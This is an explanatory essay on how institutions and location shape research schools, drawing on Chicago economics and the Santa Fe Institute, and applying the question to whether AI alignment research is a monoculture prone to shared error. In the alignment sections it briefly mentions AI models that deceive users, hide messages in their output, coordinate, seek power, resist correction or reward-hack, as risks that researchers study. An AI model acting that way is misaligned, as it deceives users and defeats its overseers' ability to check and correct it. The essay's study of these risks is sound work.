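# Whether location and institution shape research approaches, and what this means for AI alignment

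## What research schools and monocultures are, and who does alignment research

A research school is a group of researchers who share an approach to their subject, pass it on to students or recruits, and look distinct to outsiders. Well-known examples include the economics department of the University of Chicago and the Santa Fe Institute, a private research center in New Mexico. A monoculture is a field in which most work rests on the same assumptions, so that one error could undermine most of it. Scientists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether schools are good for science, and people still disagree about how much of a school's character comes from where its members work. The same ideas now appear in a newer dispute about AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems are very capable. Some critics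 call that field a monoculture, while others think its researchers agree for good reasons.

### Approaches and schools

An approach combines a problem, a set of starting assumptions, methods and standards of evidence. Two groups can study the same topic and still differ in approach. For example, two teams might both want to know whether an AI model deceives its users. One inspects the model's internal activity, while the other sets up situations that reward lying and watches what the model does. Each team may find the other's evidence unconvincing.

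*Research Schools and Their Histories* (Servos, 1993) showed that the word "school" was once close to an insult in science. The chemist Henry Armstrong complained that Wilhelm Ostwald's followers regarded "all unbelievers as heretics worthy of the stake". August Kekulé, a pupil of Justus Liebig, told younger chemists to free themselves from the spirit of the school, although Liebig's laboratory at Giessen later became historians' standard example of a successful one. In 1972, Diana Crane still reserved the word for groups that follow a leader uncritically and shut out criticism. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, thought that rival schools were rare in the sciences and their rivalries usually brief.

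Historians who studied laboratories in detail after about 1970 instead found rival schools within the same specialty that could not agree on what counted as a proper question, method or answer, and that coexisted for decades. Servos warned that historians like conflict and may have found it partly because they were looking for it. By then most of these historians used Gerald Geison's definition of a research school: a small group of mature scientists who pursue "a reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students, in the same institution and in constant direct contact.

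Geison's definition of a research school includes a shared institution. Testing whether institutions cause distinct approaches requires a looser definition, because under Geison's every school has a shared institution by definition. A group can count as a school if it shares an approach, passes it on and looks distinct to outsiders, even if its members seldom meet. How much a school needs a shared location depends on what it teaches. Servos guessed, without testing the idea, that laboratory technique is a small part of this, and that students mostly pick up a sense of which problems are worth attacking and the enthusiasm to keep going. He allowed that an unusually personal textbook, such as Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, might convey these at a distance.

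### Clustering, agreement and shared error

Clustering is the concentration of researchers in a few places or institutions, and it does not show what those researchers believe. It has persisted despite cheap travel and the internet. Olechnicka, Ploszaj and Celińska-Janowicz, in *The Geography of Scientific Collaboration* (2019), reported that the average distance between collaborating scholars is now thousands of kilometers, but that nearby collaborations still tend to outnumber distant ones.

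A research field can be geographically clustered and still varied in its approaches. Suppose that four groups forecasting floods on the same river have offices on one street, but one works from river gauges, another from a physical simulation of the valley, a third from layers of old mud and the fourth from parish records. They eat lunch together and disagree about nearly everything. The field would be scattered but uniform if the groups instead sat on four continents and had never met, but all calibrated their forecasts against the same satellite record of rainfall. If the satellite read too low, all four forecasts would tend to come out too low.

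Agreement is another separate matter. The scattered groups might disagree for years about next spring's flood and still all be wrong for the same reason. They risk correlated failure, in which several approaches fail together because of a shared cause. If the neighbors came to agree because gauges, simulation, mud and parish records all supported the same conclusion, that would be an excellent reason to believe them. An approach is independent if its success or failure does not depend on the assumptions, funder or evaluators of the others.

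Homogenization is the process by which groups that once differed come to use the same approach. Something like this happened in AI research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes Koch and Peterson's account of how several families of methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly once deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson put part of the blame on benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI developers compare their systems. Deep learning scores improve reliably as models grow, so researchers who needed a record score to publish well had much more reason to refine deep learning than to try anything else. Deep learning also worked very well, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence the benchmarks caused.

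In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett describe a monoculture as a field in which some methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the alternatives. They expect such a field to innovate less and be more vulnerable to error. They are concerned with scientists who hand over too much of their work to AI tools, but their reasoning is more general. They told Scientific American that an error in a system everyone uses spreads widely, while many kinds of minds working on a problem are more likely to notice a false assumption. Their definition groups methods, questions and viewpoints, but it helps to consider each separately when judging the risk of shared error.

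### Variety in topics, methods and assumptions

Research within a field can vary in its topics, methods and starting assumptions. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of research agendas, is one of the few attempts to record all three for alignment. For many agendas, it classifies the broad method as engineering, behavioral study of inputs and outputs, "cognitive" study of a model's internal algorithms, or mathematics and philosophy. It also gives a "target case", meaning how hard the agenda's supporters assume alignment to be. In the optimistic case, a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached its answer, and models do not easily learn to deceive. In the worst case, models seek power, hide messages in their output and coordinate with one another.

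Work that shares one of these labels can differ on another. Arb Research classifies both tests of what models can do and tests of whether models know they are being tested as behavioral. But it assigns the capability tests to an average level of difficulty and the awareness tests to the worst case, so someone who counted only methods would treat them as one kind of work.

The opposite pattern, in which several topics rest on one assumption, is more dangerous because work on all of them can fail together. Engineers of hazardous systems use several protections so that one can fail without disaster, a practice called defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2026) apply this to alignment in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique with a 1% chance of failure leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failure are far safer if their failures are independent,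 because the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the ten techniques always fail together, the risk is 10%, and nine of them add nothing.

Real cases lie in between, and even a small shared risk can make it much more likely that every technique fails. Suppose that all ten techniques rest on one assumption, that this assumption has a 1% chance of being false, and that the rest of each technique's 10% risk is independent. The chance that all ten fail is then about 1%, a hundred million times higher than if their risks were fully independent. Adding an eleventh technique built on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

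Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and three of the techniques had nearly the same weaknesses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a second AI does the rating according to written rules. In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. The last two have identical weaknesses, and human feedback differs from them only in being safe from collusion between AI systems. All three, for example, need judging an answer to be substantially easier than producing one. A list of topics would count them as three separate items and miss this overlap. Like the satellite record, a method can spread an error, but it does so through the assumption that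 the method works.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it consists of two people's judgments, which are inconsistent in at least one place. In their table, they mark iterated amplification (a technique in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs) as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in their text they write that it may be prone to both.

A paper's title gives its topic and its description of the work gives its method, but an assumption that everybody in a field shares may never be written down. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* and calls its labels for target case a best guess. The review's website also counts how many agendas address each item on a list of core problems. It lists 24 agendas for the problem that human values are hard to specify and 6 for the problem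 that an AI with a goal has reasons to resist correction. But the list of problems is one researcher's, and the website presents it as one particular view of the field, so the count won't reveal anything that people with that view have overlooked.

Complaints about sameness in the field can be about its methods or its assumptions. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) criticizes the "methodological insularity" of safety fellowships, particularly how little the field studies the people who use AI. The field could fix that problem without changing any of its assumptions.

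### Who does alignment research, and where

Alignment research is one part of AI safety, the wider field of preventing harm from AI, and many of the available counts cover the wider field. Its philosophical roots are in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the risk that a superintelligent machine would cause a catastrophe. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned such concerns into a technical agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted. Current work includes interpretability, which explains a model's behavior by studying its internal workings, and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. Researchers disagree about where the wider field ends. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025),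 in *What Is AI Safety?*, argued that it includes research on bias, privacy and misinformation, since that work also aims to reduce harm from AI, though many safety researchers treat it as marginal. Their definition would make AI safety look much more varied than the usual one does, even though the research itself would be the same.

Frontier labs, nonprofits, universities and government institutes do most alignment research. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they have their own safety teams. The nonprofits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models. University centers include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and government institutes include the UK's AI Security Institute. The field's early bases included Oxford and Cambridge. *A genealogy of AI safety*,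 a dataset of events from 2005 to June 2026, begins with the opening of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Researchers now gather mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley and San Francisco. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community there in which colleagues, friends, partners and funders overlap heavily. Researchers also move between these kinds of organization and meet at events such as the *London Alignment Workshop*. Its speakers came from Google DeepMind, Oxford and Apollo Research, among others, and the discussion was off the record by default.

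Frontier labs pay for their own alignment teams out of revenue and investment. Many nonprofits and training programs, and some university groups, rely on donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and took up AI risk early. The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Governments have become large funders since about 2023, and venture capitalists now back safety startups. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer and paid for Arb Research's catalogue, so their descriptions of the field are not fully independent of its funders.

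### The questions in dispute

People who write about this subject disagree on four questions, and answering one does not settle the others. For example, someone can consistently think that place hardly matters and that alignment research is still a monoculture.

- Does place cause distinct approaches? Chicago and Santa Fe may have shaped the people who worked there, or they may have hired people who already thought alike.
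- How concentrated is alignment research? The answer can differ for topics, authors, funders and tools, and none of these is a direct measure of shared assumptions.
- Does separation help a field find the truth? Groups that hear little from one another may keep an unpopular idea alive long enough to test it. They may also waste years on a mistake that somebody elsewhere has already found.
- Which funding and organizational structures keep approaches independent? A second funder adds little if its staff ask the same advisers which projects are promising.

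## The view that place and institution create distinct approaches

People who think that institutions shape research usually argue that they do so by deciding what newcomers must learn, who criticizes their work, which projects get money and where the results appear. If one group controls all of this for long enough, its members may come to share an approach that they would not have developed elsewhere. Location matters in this account because much of the process happens face to face. The histories of Chicago economics and the Santa Fe Institute are the best evidence for this view, although they support the importance of institutions more than that of location.

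### How Chicago trained its economists

In 1962 the UCLA economist H. Laurence Miller tried to describe the typical Chicago economist. *Identifying a “Chicago School” of Economics* (Medema, 2022) quotes his description. Miller's Chicago economist was among the profession's strongest defenders of free markets, treated real markets as if they worked like ideal ones, applied economics to "every nook and cranny of life" and put great weight on testing hypotheses.

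The shared method was price theory, the study of how prices guide people and firms in using scarce resources. To explain why farmers switch to a new kind of seed, a price theorist starts with what each farmer would gain by switching, and looks at tradition or ignorance only if the gain doesn't explain enough. In the 1950s, one of Chicago's research groups studied such a case, the spread of hybrid corn.

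Johan van Overtveldt, who wrote a history of the school, credited its success to hard work, a belief that economics is a true science, promotion on academic merit alone, fierce debate, and the university's geographic and academic isolation. Emmett (2011), in *Sharpening Tools in the Workshop*, argued instead that the department's organization produced the culture van Overtveldt admired. Theodore Schultz, who headed the department from 1946 to 1962, believed that successful research came from good organization rather than a string of coincidences. Under him, the department built its "workshop system".

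These workshops were more like laboratories than ordinary seminars, and Emmett traces part of their origin to an attempt to design a laboratory for applied economics. The department's brochure for students, *Chicago. Program of advanced instruction and research training in economics. 1956-57*, described the Workshop in Money and Banking, which Milton Friedman and Phillip Cagan ran. Students needed an instructor's consent to join and had to work there full time. They took part in a continuing investigation of how money affects business cycles, and each also did their own project in the same area, which was supposed to produce a publishable report. The workshop also helped award its own postdoctoral fellowships. A student there learned economics by working for months on a senior economist's problem, while that economist and the other students watched.

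Chicago's doctoral students all learned the same tools before joining a research group. They had to pass written examinations in price theory and in monetary theory and banking, and could choose only their third field. Price theory was also the normal prerequisite for advanced courses in agricultural economics, labor economics and public finance. The research groups then applied it to subjects as different as Soviet farming, trade unions, federal taxes and the development of Chile. Emmett thinks this combination of common tools and separate workshops allowed the Chicago approach to spread from one field to the next, and eventually beyond economics. The common tools would also have made criticism across fields easier, since somebody who studied unions could find the weak point in a paper on farm subsidies if its argument was built the way they had been taught.

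The university sometimes hired its own former students. Aaron Director, who had been a student and colleague of the economist Henry Simons at Chicago, returned in 1946 to take Simons's place at the Law School. George Stigler took his doctorate at Chicago in 1938 and came back as a professor in 1958. But the department always included people who did not share the Chicago view. Lloyd Metzler, a Keynesian, was still a full professor in 1956. When Miller published his description, Stigler objected that Chicago economists differed a great deal among themselves and had much in common with everybody else. Medema found 73 publications from 1949 to 1962 that mentioned a Chicago school, and until Stigler's reply only one was by an economist then working at Chicago. Former students used the label early on, but mostly outsiders spread it, so it may exaggerate how uniform the department was.

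The university also ran the *Journal of Political Economy*, and the department issued its main research in a series called "Studies in Economics". The journal gave Chicago economists an outlet when the rest of the profession was ignoring them. In 1949 it published a review by Stigler, then at Columbia, of a book meant to report what economists agreed on, produced under a committee of the American Economic Association. He complained that the book's authors were too much alike and that whole schools of thought were missing, including Chicago's. The journal was also open to critics, and later published Miller's unwelcome portrait.

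Money came from several kinds of patron. In 1955–56 the Ford, Earhart and Falk foundations paid some of the department's fellows, and the Chicago retailer Sears, Roebuck paid three others, all agricultural economists. The department's own agricultural research office recommended students for the Sears fellowships, so the people who set the research projects also influenced who got the money. The William Volker Charities Fund of Kansas City had a more political purpose. It was the most important supporter of Chicago economics and paid for Friedman's travel and lectures, according to a review of a Friedman biography on the history site Bunk.

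### How Santa Fe brought physicists and economists together

The Santa Fe Institute began with weekly conversations at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Conception to birth*, German describes how the chemist George Cowan gathered senior colleagues there in 1982 to discuss problems that fell between disciplines. They thought universities were badly suited to such problems. A physicist and a biologist who wanted to work together had to seek funding from physics or from biology, and funders in either field had little reason to support them. The founders decided from the start that their institute would have no departments. They incorporated it in 1984 and held two workshops that fall.

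Other famous features of the institute came partly from a shortage of money. The founders wanted a graduate university, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but the institute's whole budget in 1986 was $97,000. It became a place that people visited, without tenured posts, and still is. In a recent job notice, *Complexity Postdoctoral Fellowship (multiple positions) at Santa Fe Institute*, the institute reported an average of 12 resident faculty and 17 postdoctoral fellows, compared with more than 100 external faculty and 1,000 visitors a year.

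A bank brought economics to the Santa Fe Institute. Citicorp had lost heavily on loans to Latin America, and John Reed, soon to be its chief executive, wanted to know why its economists hadn't foreseen the losses. He paid for a ten-day meeting in September 1987, where economists and scientists took turns explaining their fields. Kenneth Arrow, a mainstream economist and Nobel laureate, invited ten economists, and Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, invited ten natural and computer scientists. Fontana (2009), in *The Santa Fe Perspective on Economics*, repeats an account in which Anderson listened to the economists' assumptions and asked, "And you guys really believe that?" Citicorp then committed $1 million over four years to a resident economics program, which opened in 1988 under the economist W. Brian Arthur.

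Over the next decade that program developed its own approach. *Process and Emergence in the Economy* (Arthur, Durlauf and Lane, 1997) contrasts it with standard economics on several points. The table combines that comparison with Fontana's account of what the economists presented in 1987.

| | Standard economics | Santa Fe economics |
|---|---|---|
| How people decide | They work out the best choice from what they know and update their beliefs by the rules of probability | They try rough rules, keep those that work and replace the rest |
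| How people affect one another | Through market prices, or in games where everyone deals with everyone | Through sparse networks, social roles and institutions |
| What happens to an early lead | Feedback tends to shrink it | It can grow, because returns may increase |
| Where the economy ends up | In an equilibrium, where nobody has a reason to change | Possibly nowhere stable, because new products and habits keep creating openings |
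| How to study it | Equations and proofs | Often computer simulations of many different agents |

The difference over increasing returns, Arthur's subject at the 1987 meeting, shows how much can follow from one assumption. Suppose two incompatible video formats, A and B, go on sale. Half the buyers think A is worth 10 points more than B, and the other half think the opposite. Each existing user also adds one point to a format's value for the next buyer, because there are more people to swap films with. While the formats have similar numbers of users, people buy the one they prefer. Once A is more than 10 users ahead, even people who prefer B will buy A, so A's lead keeps growing. If buyers arrive in random order, one format will sooner or later get that far ahead by luck, and it need not be the better one. Without the extra point per user, each format would keep about half the market.

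The assumption about how people decide had a similar effect. Arthur illustrated it with El Farol, a bar down the road from the former convent that the institute rented. Suppose 100 people each want to go only if fewer than 60 turn up. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, so people have to use different rules of thumb and revise them over time.

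Critics of economics had made similar complaints for decades, but most economists ignored them because nobody had an equally rigorous method for studying such behavior. The computer scientist John Holland brought such a method, "genetic algorithms", to Santa Fe. In a genetic algorithm, a computer keeps a population of possible solutions, copies the more successful ones and recombines their parts to make new ones. Arthur, Holland and their colleagues used these ideas to build an artificial stock market in which simulated investors kept testing and replacing their own forecasting rules. The market produced bubbles and long periods of volatility. The standard result, in which all investors share the same correct expectations, was possible but unlikely.

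This work is good evidence that institutions can matter, because an ordinary economics department would have had little reason to employ Holland. It doesn't show that the ideas originated in Santa Fe, however. Arthur and colleagues acknowledged that economists were already studying nonlinear dynamics and positive feedback by the mid-1980s, and Fontana describes the institute as a catalyst that combined existing ideas and eventually got credit for starting them.

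### How contact turns into a shared approach

Newcomers to a research group have to pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to write all of it down. A published paper contains the final argument, but someone who was there while it was developed may also remember the versions that failed and why the group gave up on them. In the introduction to *Knowledge and Networks*, Glückler, Lazega and Hammer (2017) describe knowledge as often "sticky", meaning hard to move to or reproduce in another place. They add that people can learn from their neighbors by being there and watching. Santa Fe's founders saw something similar in the 1980s, when they tried to set up formal networks of researchers around topics such as immunology and cognition. None of the networks fully came together, but the economics program, which brought people to live in Santa Fe, did. That program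 also had a million dollars from Citicorp, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Recruitment then determines who gets this education. At Chicago the instructors chose which students could enter the workshop. In 1984 Cowan described Santa Fe's method as "picking the people, not the topics". Arthur (2013), in *Complexity Economics*, recalls spending an academic year recruiting for the new program, with much help from Arrow and Anderson. A group that picks people who already like its questions will have less to teach them. It will also look more influential than it is, since some of its members would have worked the same way anywhere.

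Once people have arrived, they get criticism from the same few colleagues every week. They learn to answer the usual objections in advance, which improves their work, but they also learn which assumptions nobody will challenge. Members of a seminar who all accept price theory can harshly criticize a careless use of it without ever asking whether it was the right tool. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), the sociologist Randall Collins gave more weight to emotion. He argued that repeated meetings with a shared focus give people confidence and energy, and that eminent thinkers tend to come in chains of teachers and pupils. He also thought that a field has only enough attention for about three to six rival schools at a time, so a school is held together partly by having rivals to argue against.

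Local money and a friendly publisher protect the group while its ideas are still unpopular. Over dinner in 1986, Jack Campbell, a former governor of New Mexico, asked the head of the National Science Foundation how it could support anything new if experts reviewed proposals from experts in their own field. The foundation gave the Santa Fe Institute $250,000 a year. The institute could also print its own working papers and conference volumes, so its economists could publish a simulation without first persuading journal editors that simulations counted as economics.

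Historians of science have described this combination before. Medema cites Jack Morrell, who wrote in 1972 that research schools tend to have a charismatic leader, a distinctive program, a way to attract and train recruits, loyalty among members, access to publication and enough money. Geison's later definition added constant direct contact, the only one of these features that depends on being in the same place. Glückler and colleagues caution that distance alone cannot explain who interacts with whom, because people also choose when to travel and how to communicate.

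Researchers who conform to a school of thought gain rewards, including citations. In *Positioning Knowledge*, Upham, Rosenkopf and Ungar (2010) studied more than 113,000 papers published in 41 management journals between 1956 and 2002. They grouped papers with similar reference lists into schools, and repeated the grouping in overlapping ten-year windows so that schools could appear, merge and die out. A little over half of the papers belonged to no school. After controlling for journal, year, co-authorship and reference list length, they found that papers within a school received about 15 more citations on average.

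Upham and colleagues measured how far each paper's references differed from the average for its school. Papers that differed moderately were cited most, and those one standard deviation closer to the average or farther from it received about three fewer citations. An author who wants readers therefore does best to join a school and bring in something from outside it, but not too much.

The 15 citations probably overstate the effect of membership. A popular topic attracts many readers and produces many papers with similar references, so those papers would be cited often even if belonging to a school didn't help. When Upham and colleagues shuffled the papers among schools at random, the advantage vanished. This shows that their groupings reflect a real pattern, but it doesn't distinguish a school from a popular topic. They also defined schools by shared references, so the schools have no location.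 The study is evidence that belonging to a school brings more citations, and that reward could keep an approach going after its members have scattered.

### Founders and patrons as the alternative explanation

Skeptics can accept all of these mechanisms and still doubt that they explain most of the difference between approaches. Perhaps Friedman and Stigler would have practiced Chicago economics, and Arthur Santa Fe economics, wherever they worked. The institutions would then have been places where like-minded people gathered, and patrons would have funded them because they already liked the conclusions.

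Chicago's history gives good reason to doubt that location caused the Chicago school's approach. The Cowles Commission, a group of highly mathematical economists who were much friendlier to economic planning than the school was, was also housed at the University of Chicago in the 1940s. Medema calls the two groups "poles apart" in both method and policy. The earliest published use of the label that he found is from 1948, when Jan Tinbergen wrote of "la scuola di Chicago" and meant the Cowles economists. In *Entrenching disciplinary competence*, Emmett recounts the standard story that the economics department changed during the 1930s and 1940s from a "mixed bag" of early Chicago types, institutionalists and quantitative economists into a unified program. Miller also counted a substantial number of members of the school who had never studied or taught at Chicago.

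Individuals clearly mattered to the change. Law & Liberty's *The Punctuated Evolution of Chicago Economics*, a review of a book by Lanny Ebenstein, singles out several arrivals and departures in 1946, when Jacob Viner left for Princeton, Simons died, Friedman joined the department and Director returned to the university. Martin Bronfenbrenner, who had trained at Chicago, thought the break was so sharp that anyone who insisted on the label "Chicago school" should speak of two. But Schultz also became head of the department in 1946, and the workshops followed within a few years. The new people and the new organization arrived almost together, so we cannot tell from the timing which mattered more.

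Some of the ideas were older than the workshops. In 1945 Simons wrote a memorandum proposing an institute at Chicago to keep classical liberal economics alive. He thought this tradition was "almost unrepresented among the great universities, save for Chicago" and would soon disappear there too without special measures. The memorandum supports the view that the politics came from the founders, but it also shows that one founder didn't expect the ideas to survive without an institution to support them.

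Historians disagree more about the patrons. Van Horn (2009), in *How should the rise of the Chicago school be explained?*, discusses the historian Craufurd Goodwin's observation that by the end of the 1940s prominent business people were backing free-market economists, all of whom had ties to Chicago. Friedman strongly denied that business patronage explained anything. Van Horn criticized van Overtveldt for treating this denial as decisive, and Friedman was not a neutral witness. Viner, who had taught at Chicago for years, attended a conference that Chicago economists organized in 1951 and called its organization and funding "ideologically loaded". Van Horn and Philip Mirowski connect the school to a wider political movement in their chapter *The Rise of the Chicago School of Economics and the Birth of Neoliberalism*.

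The patrons' money explains the school's public reach better than its method. Friedman's lectures for the Volker Fund became *Capitalism and Freedom*, which reached readers far outside the university. But the examinations and workshops explain more directly than political donations why people who studied household consumption or stocks of grain used the same tools as Friedman. Still, we can't observe how the same economists would have worked in the 1950s without the workshops. Economists have since used statistical methods to look for a difference between "freshwater" departments such as Chicago and "saltwater" ones on the coasts.

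Santa Fe supports the founders' side more strongly. Arthur had written a long list of objections to mainstream economics by 1979, five years before the institute existed, and Holland had been developing his algorithms for two decades. Gell-Mann told Web of Stories that he had personally recruited some of the early participants. The economics changed whenever the leadership did. Under Arthur the program moved away from the mainstream, and Lawrence Blume and Steven Durlauf steered it back after taking over in 1995. Durlauf had co-written the 1997 introduction that set Santa Fe economics against standard economics, but in 2006 he and Blume introduced the next volume in the series by denying that its models rejected standard economics. Samuel Bowles, a later director, replaced the program with one on behavioral science. Fontana attributes the shift in tone mainly to a change in people and objectives,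 and notes that the later leaders had closer ties to Arrow, who had always wanted the new methods to supplement standard economics.

The ease with which Santa Fe changed direction suggests that it did not shape its members strongly, but it lacked the parts of Chicago's system that pass an approach on. It had no degree program or compulsory examinations, and its policy was to replace resident researchers quickly. Chicago kept students for years, tested all of them on the same theory and later hired some of them back. Its approach lasted much better, even if Bronfenbrenner was right about 1946. Two cases can't prove much, but the contrast fits the idea that sustaining an approach takes training and hiring, not just a shared location.

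Santa Fe's ideas did survive, mostly in other places. Beinhocker, del Rio-Chanona and five colleagues wrote the introduction to a fourth volume in the series that began with the 1987 meeting. Only two of the seven list the Santa Fe Institute as an affiliation, and both also work at Oxford. The others are based in Oxford, London, Vienna and elsewhere in Europe.

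## The view that online access and journal rankings make research more alike

Easy long-distance contact lets economists in Oxford, London and Vienna carry on Santa Fe's ideas. Some researchers think it also weakens local schools of thought, since a scientist who can talk to anybody has less reason to learn from nearby colleagues. Others blame the way universities judge research. If every department promotes people for publishing in the same few journals, young researchers everywhere may learn to write the same kind of paper. The evidence about the internet is mixed. The evidence about rankings is more consistent, but most of it comes from economics and from Britain, and much of it from people with a stake in the answer.

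### Cheap contact and the choice of colleagues

In *Electronic Communities*, two economists of information technology, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), explained how the internet could divide people into separate groups, at a time when many expected it to unite them. Their argument starts from the fact that people can give their attention to only a few others, however many they can reach. When contact is difficult, they give it to their neighbors, whose interests vary, but easier contact lets them choose people who share their own interests.

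Their example is a town where the butcher, the brewer and the baker talk to one another because nobody else is nearby. When the baker can reach every other town, she may spend all her time with other bakers, learning more about bread and less about meat and beer. In a numerical example, twelve people with three kinds of knowledge switched from local contacts to contacts with the same kind of knowledge as their own. The average similarity between two people's knowledge fell from 0.77 to 0.27, the same as if nobody had talked to anyone.

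Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson applied the idea to scientists in an article for *Science*, where they warned that worldwide collaboration by specialty could reduce contact between disciplines in the same place. The conclusion that places will become alike requires a further step, because each neighborhood in their example already starts with a similar mix of people. If Chicago's labor economists take their standards from labor economists everywhere, and its finance specialists from finance specialists everywhere, the two groups will have little in common that is peculiar to Chicago. The department, like its rivals, will then be a sample of the world's specialties.

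Online access doesn't have to separate people into narrower groups. If people want more variety than their neighbors offer, easier contact mixes them instead, as when a physicist uses it to find economists. The outcome depends on whether people's preferences are narrower than their surroundings. Having time for more contacts doesn't by itself increase mixing, because people may just add contacts in their own field. In *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, a later version of the work, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson proved that knowledge in different communities diverges once people can reach more contacts than they can handle, but the proof still depends on what people prefer, so theory can't settle whether scientists will mix or separate.

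Rosenblat and Mobius (2004), in *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?*, tested the idea on economists. In their model, people of two types alternate around a circle, and each person starts four projects at a time. Two are always with nearby people of the same type. Each of the other two is either with a nearby person of the other type or, if the project is good enough to justify the effort of contact, with a distant person of the same type. If *p* is the chance that a distant project is good enough, the average share of projects within one's own type is (1 + *p*)/2. If easier contact raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.6, that share rises from 60% to 80%, so the two types work together less. News also travels around the circle faster, because the distant projects act as shortcuts. Researchers in a field can therefore hear about new results sooner even as its specialties collaborate less with each other.

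Rosenblat and Mobius studied coauthored papers in eight leading economics journals. Among pairs of authors who both worked in the United States, the share who worked more than 200 kilometers apart rose from 43% before 1980 to 50% in the 1980s and 55% in the 1990s. They estimated that a possible project with a distant American colleague was about 30% more likely to go ahead in the 1990s than in the 1980s, while a possible project with a colleague from dissimilar fields was about 20% less likely to go ahead.

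The second estimate is less certain than the first. For American pairs it was only weakly significant, and in one of four versions of the analysis it was not significant. Pairs with one foreign author showed a clearer preference for similar colleagues but no clear shift toward distance, although under the theory the two should occur together. Both estimates also depend on the assumption that the pool of possible coauthors stayed the same between the decades.

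Rosenblat and Mobius measured similarity by how much two authors' past papers overlapped across 17 fields. A Chicago labor economist and a labor economist who rejected Chicago's approach would count as similar. So the study is some evidence that specialties drifted apart, but it doesn't show whether departments came to share an approach. Inside Higher Ed reported another study that bears more closely on that question. In the early 1970s, 32% of the articles that professors at elite institutions published in top economics journals had a coauthor from a non-elite one, and by 2004 the figure was 61%. The researchers thought the internet had made a job in a top department less valuable for research, because people elsewhere could now get the same knowledge. If so, famous departments have less influence than they once did over who learns what.

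Location still strongly influences who works with whom. Hennemann, Rybski and Liefner (2011), in *The Myth of Global Science Collaboration*, compared the collaborations that took place with all those that could have, in six fields including Bluetooth and bird flu. From 2004 to 2008, organizations in the same country were 10 to 50 times more likely to publish together than organizations in different countries. Collaboration within a country fell steeply with distance, but distance hardly affected collaboration between countries. Hennemann and colleagues suspected that the way governments set up large research grants explains much of the effect of borders.

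Over a longer period, international collaboration has become more regional. Fitzgerald, Ojanperä and O'Clery (2021), in *Is academia becoming more localised?*, examined papers from 1970 to 2018 whose authors worked in more than one country. Before 2000, the countries that often published together tended to share a colonial or political history. Since then, the groups have increasingly matched geographic regions, and collaboration within regions has grown relative to collaboration between them. This is evidence against the view that the internet has made location irrelevant. But it doesn't show that research approaches differ by region, because chemists in Norway and Britain could write more papers together without developing a distinctly northern European approach to chemistry.

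### Online reading and the range of papers cited

The internet also changed how scientists find papers. Someone leafing through a printed journal passes dozens of articles that seem irrelevant, and occasionally finds one that matters, but someone searching online skips them. Evans (2008) argued in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* that searching and following links quickly shows researchers what others think is important, which may speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas they build on.

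Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, combined citation records with data on when each journal put its issues online and how far back the online issues went. He compared each journal with itself over time, so that lasting differences between journals would not distort the result, and adjusted for the general growth in citations and the length of articles and reference lists. As more back issues became available online, authors cited newer articles and fewer different ones. His model predicts that five more years of free and commercial online access would cut the number of different articles cited in an average journal from 600 to 200. Ten more years of commercial access would raise the concentration of citations within a journal by nearly 20%. Free access slightly lowered concentration within journals but raised it within subfields.

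Canadian researchers soon objected that citations as a whole were spreading out. Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, followed citations to about 27 million papers. In the natural sciences and engineering, 23% of the papers published in 1990 accounted for 80% of that year's citations, compared with 28% for papers from 2005. The figure rose from 24% to 33% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. The share of papers that nobody cited also fell. Only the humanities showed no trend, perhaps because scholars there mostly cite books.

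The two studies look like a flat contradiction, but they asked different questions.

| | Evans | Larivière and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Each journal or subfield with itself, as more of it went online | Whole disciplines, from one year to the next |
| Online access | Years of issues available | No measure |
| Citations counted | Mainly those to articles from the previous 20 years | Those a paper received within two or five years |
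| Growth of the literature | Adjusted for | Part of the trend |
| Result | More online access went with fewer articles cited | Citations spread over a larger share of papers |

Evans found that the number of different articles cited rose every year, but argued that it would have risen faster without online access. Suppose that researchers in a field cited 1,000 different articles in 1995 and 1,300 in 2005, but would have cited 1,500 in 2005 if the journals had stayed on paper. Online access would then have cut the number by 200, even though the total rose by 300. The result can also depend on whether citations are compared within specialties or across a whole discipline. If a discipline splits into more specialties, each can concentrate on its own favorite papers while citations across the discipline spread out, which is the pattern Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had in mind.

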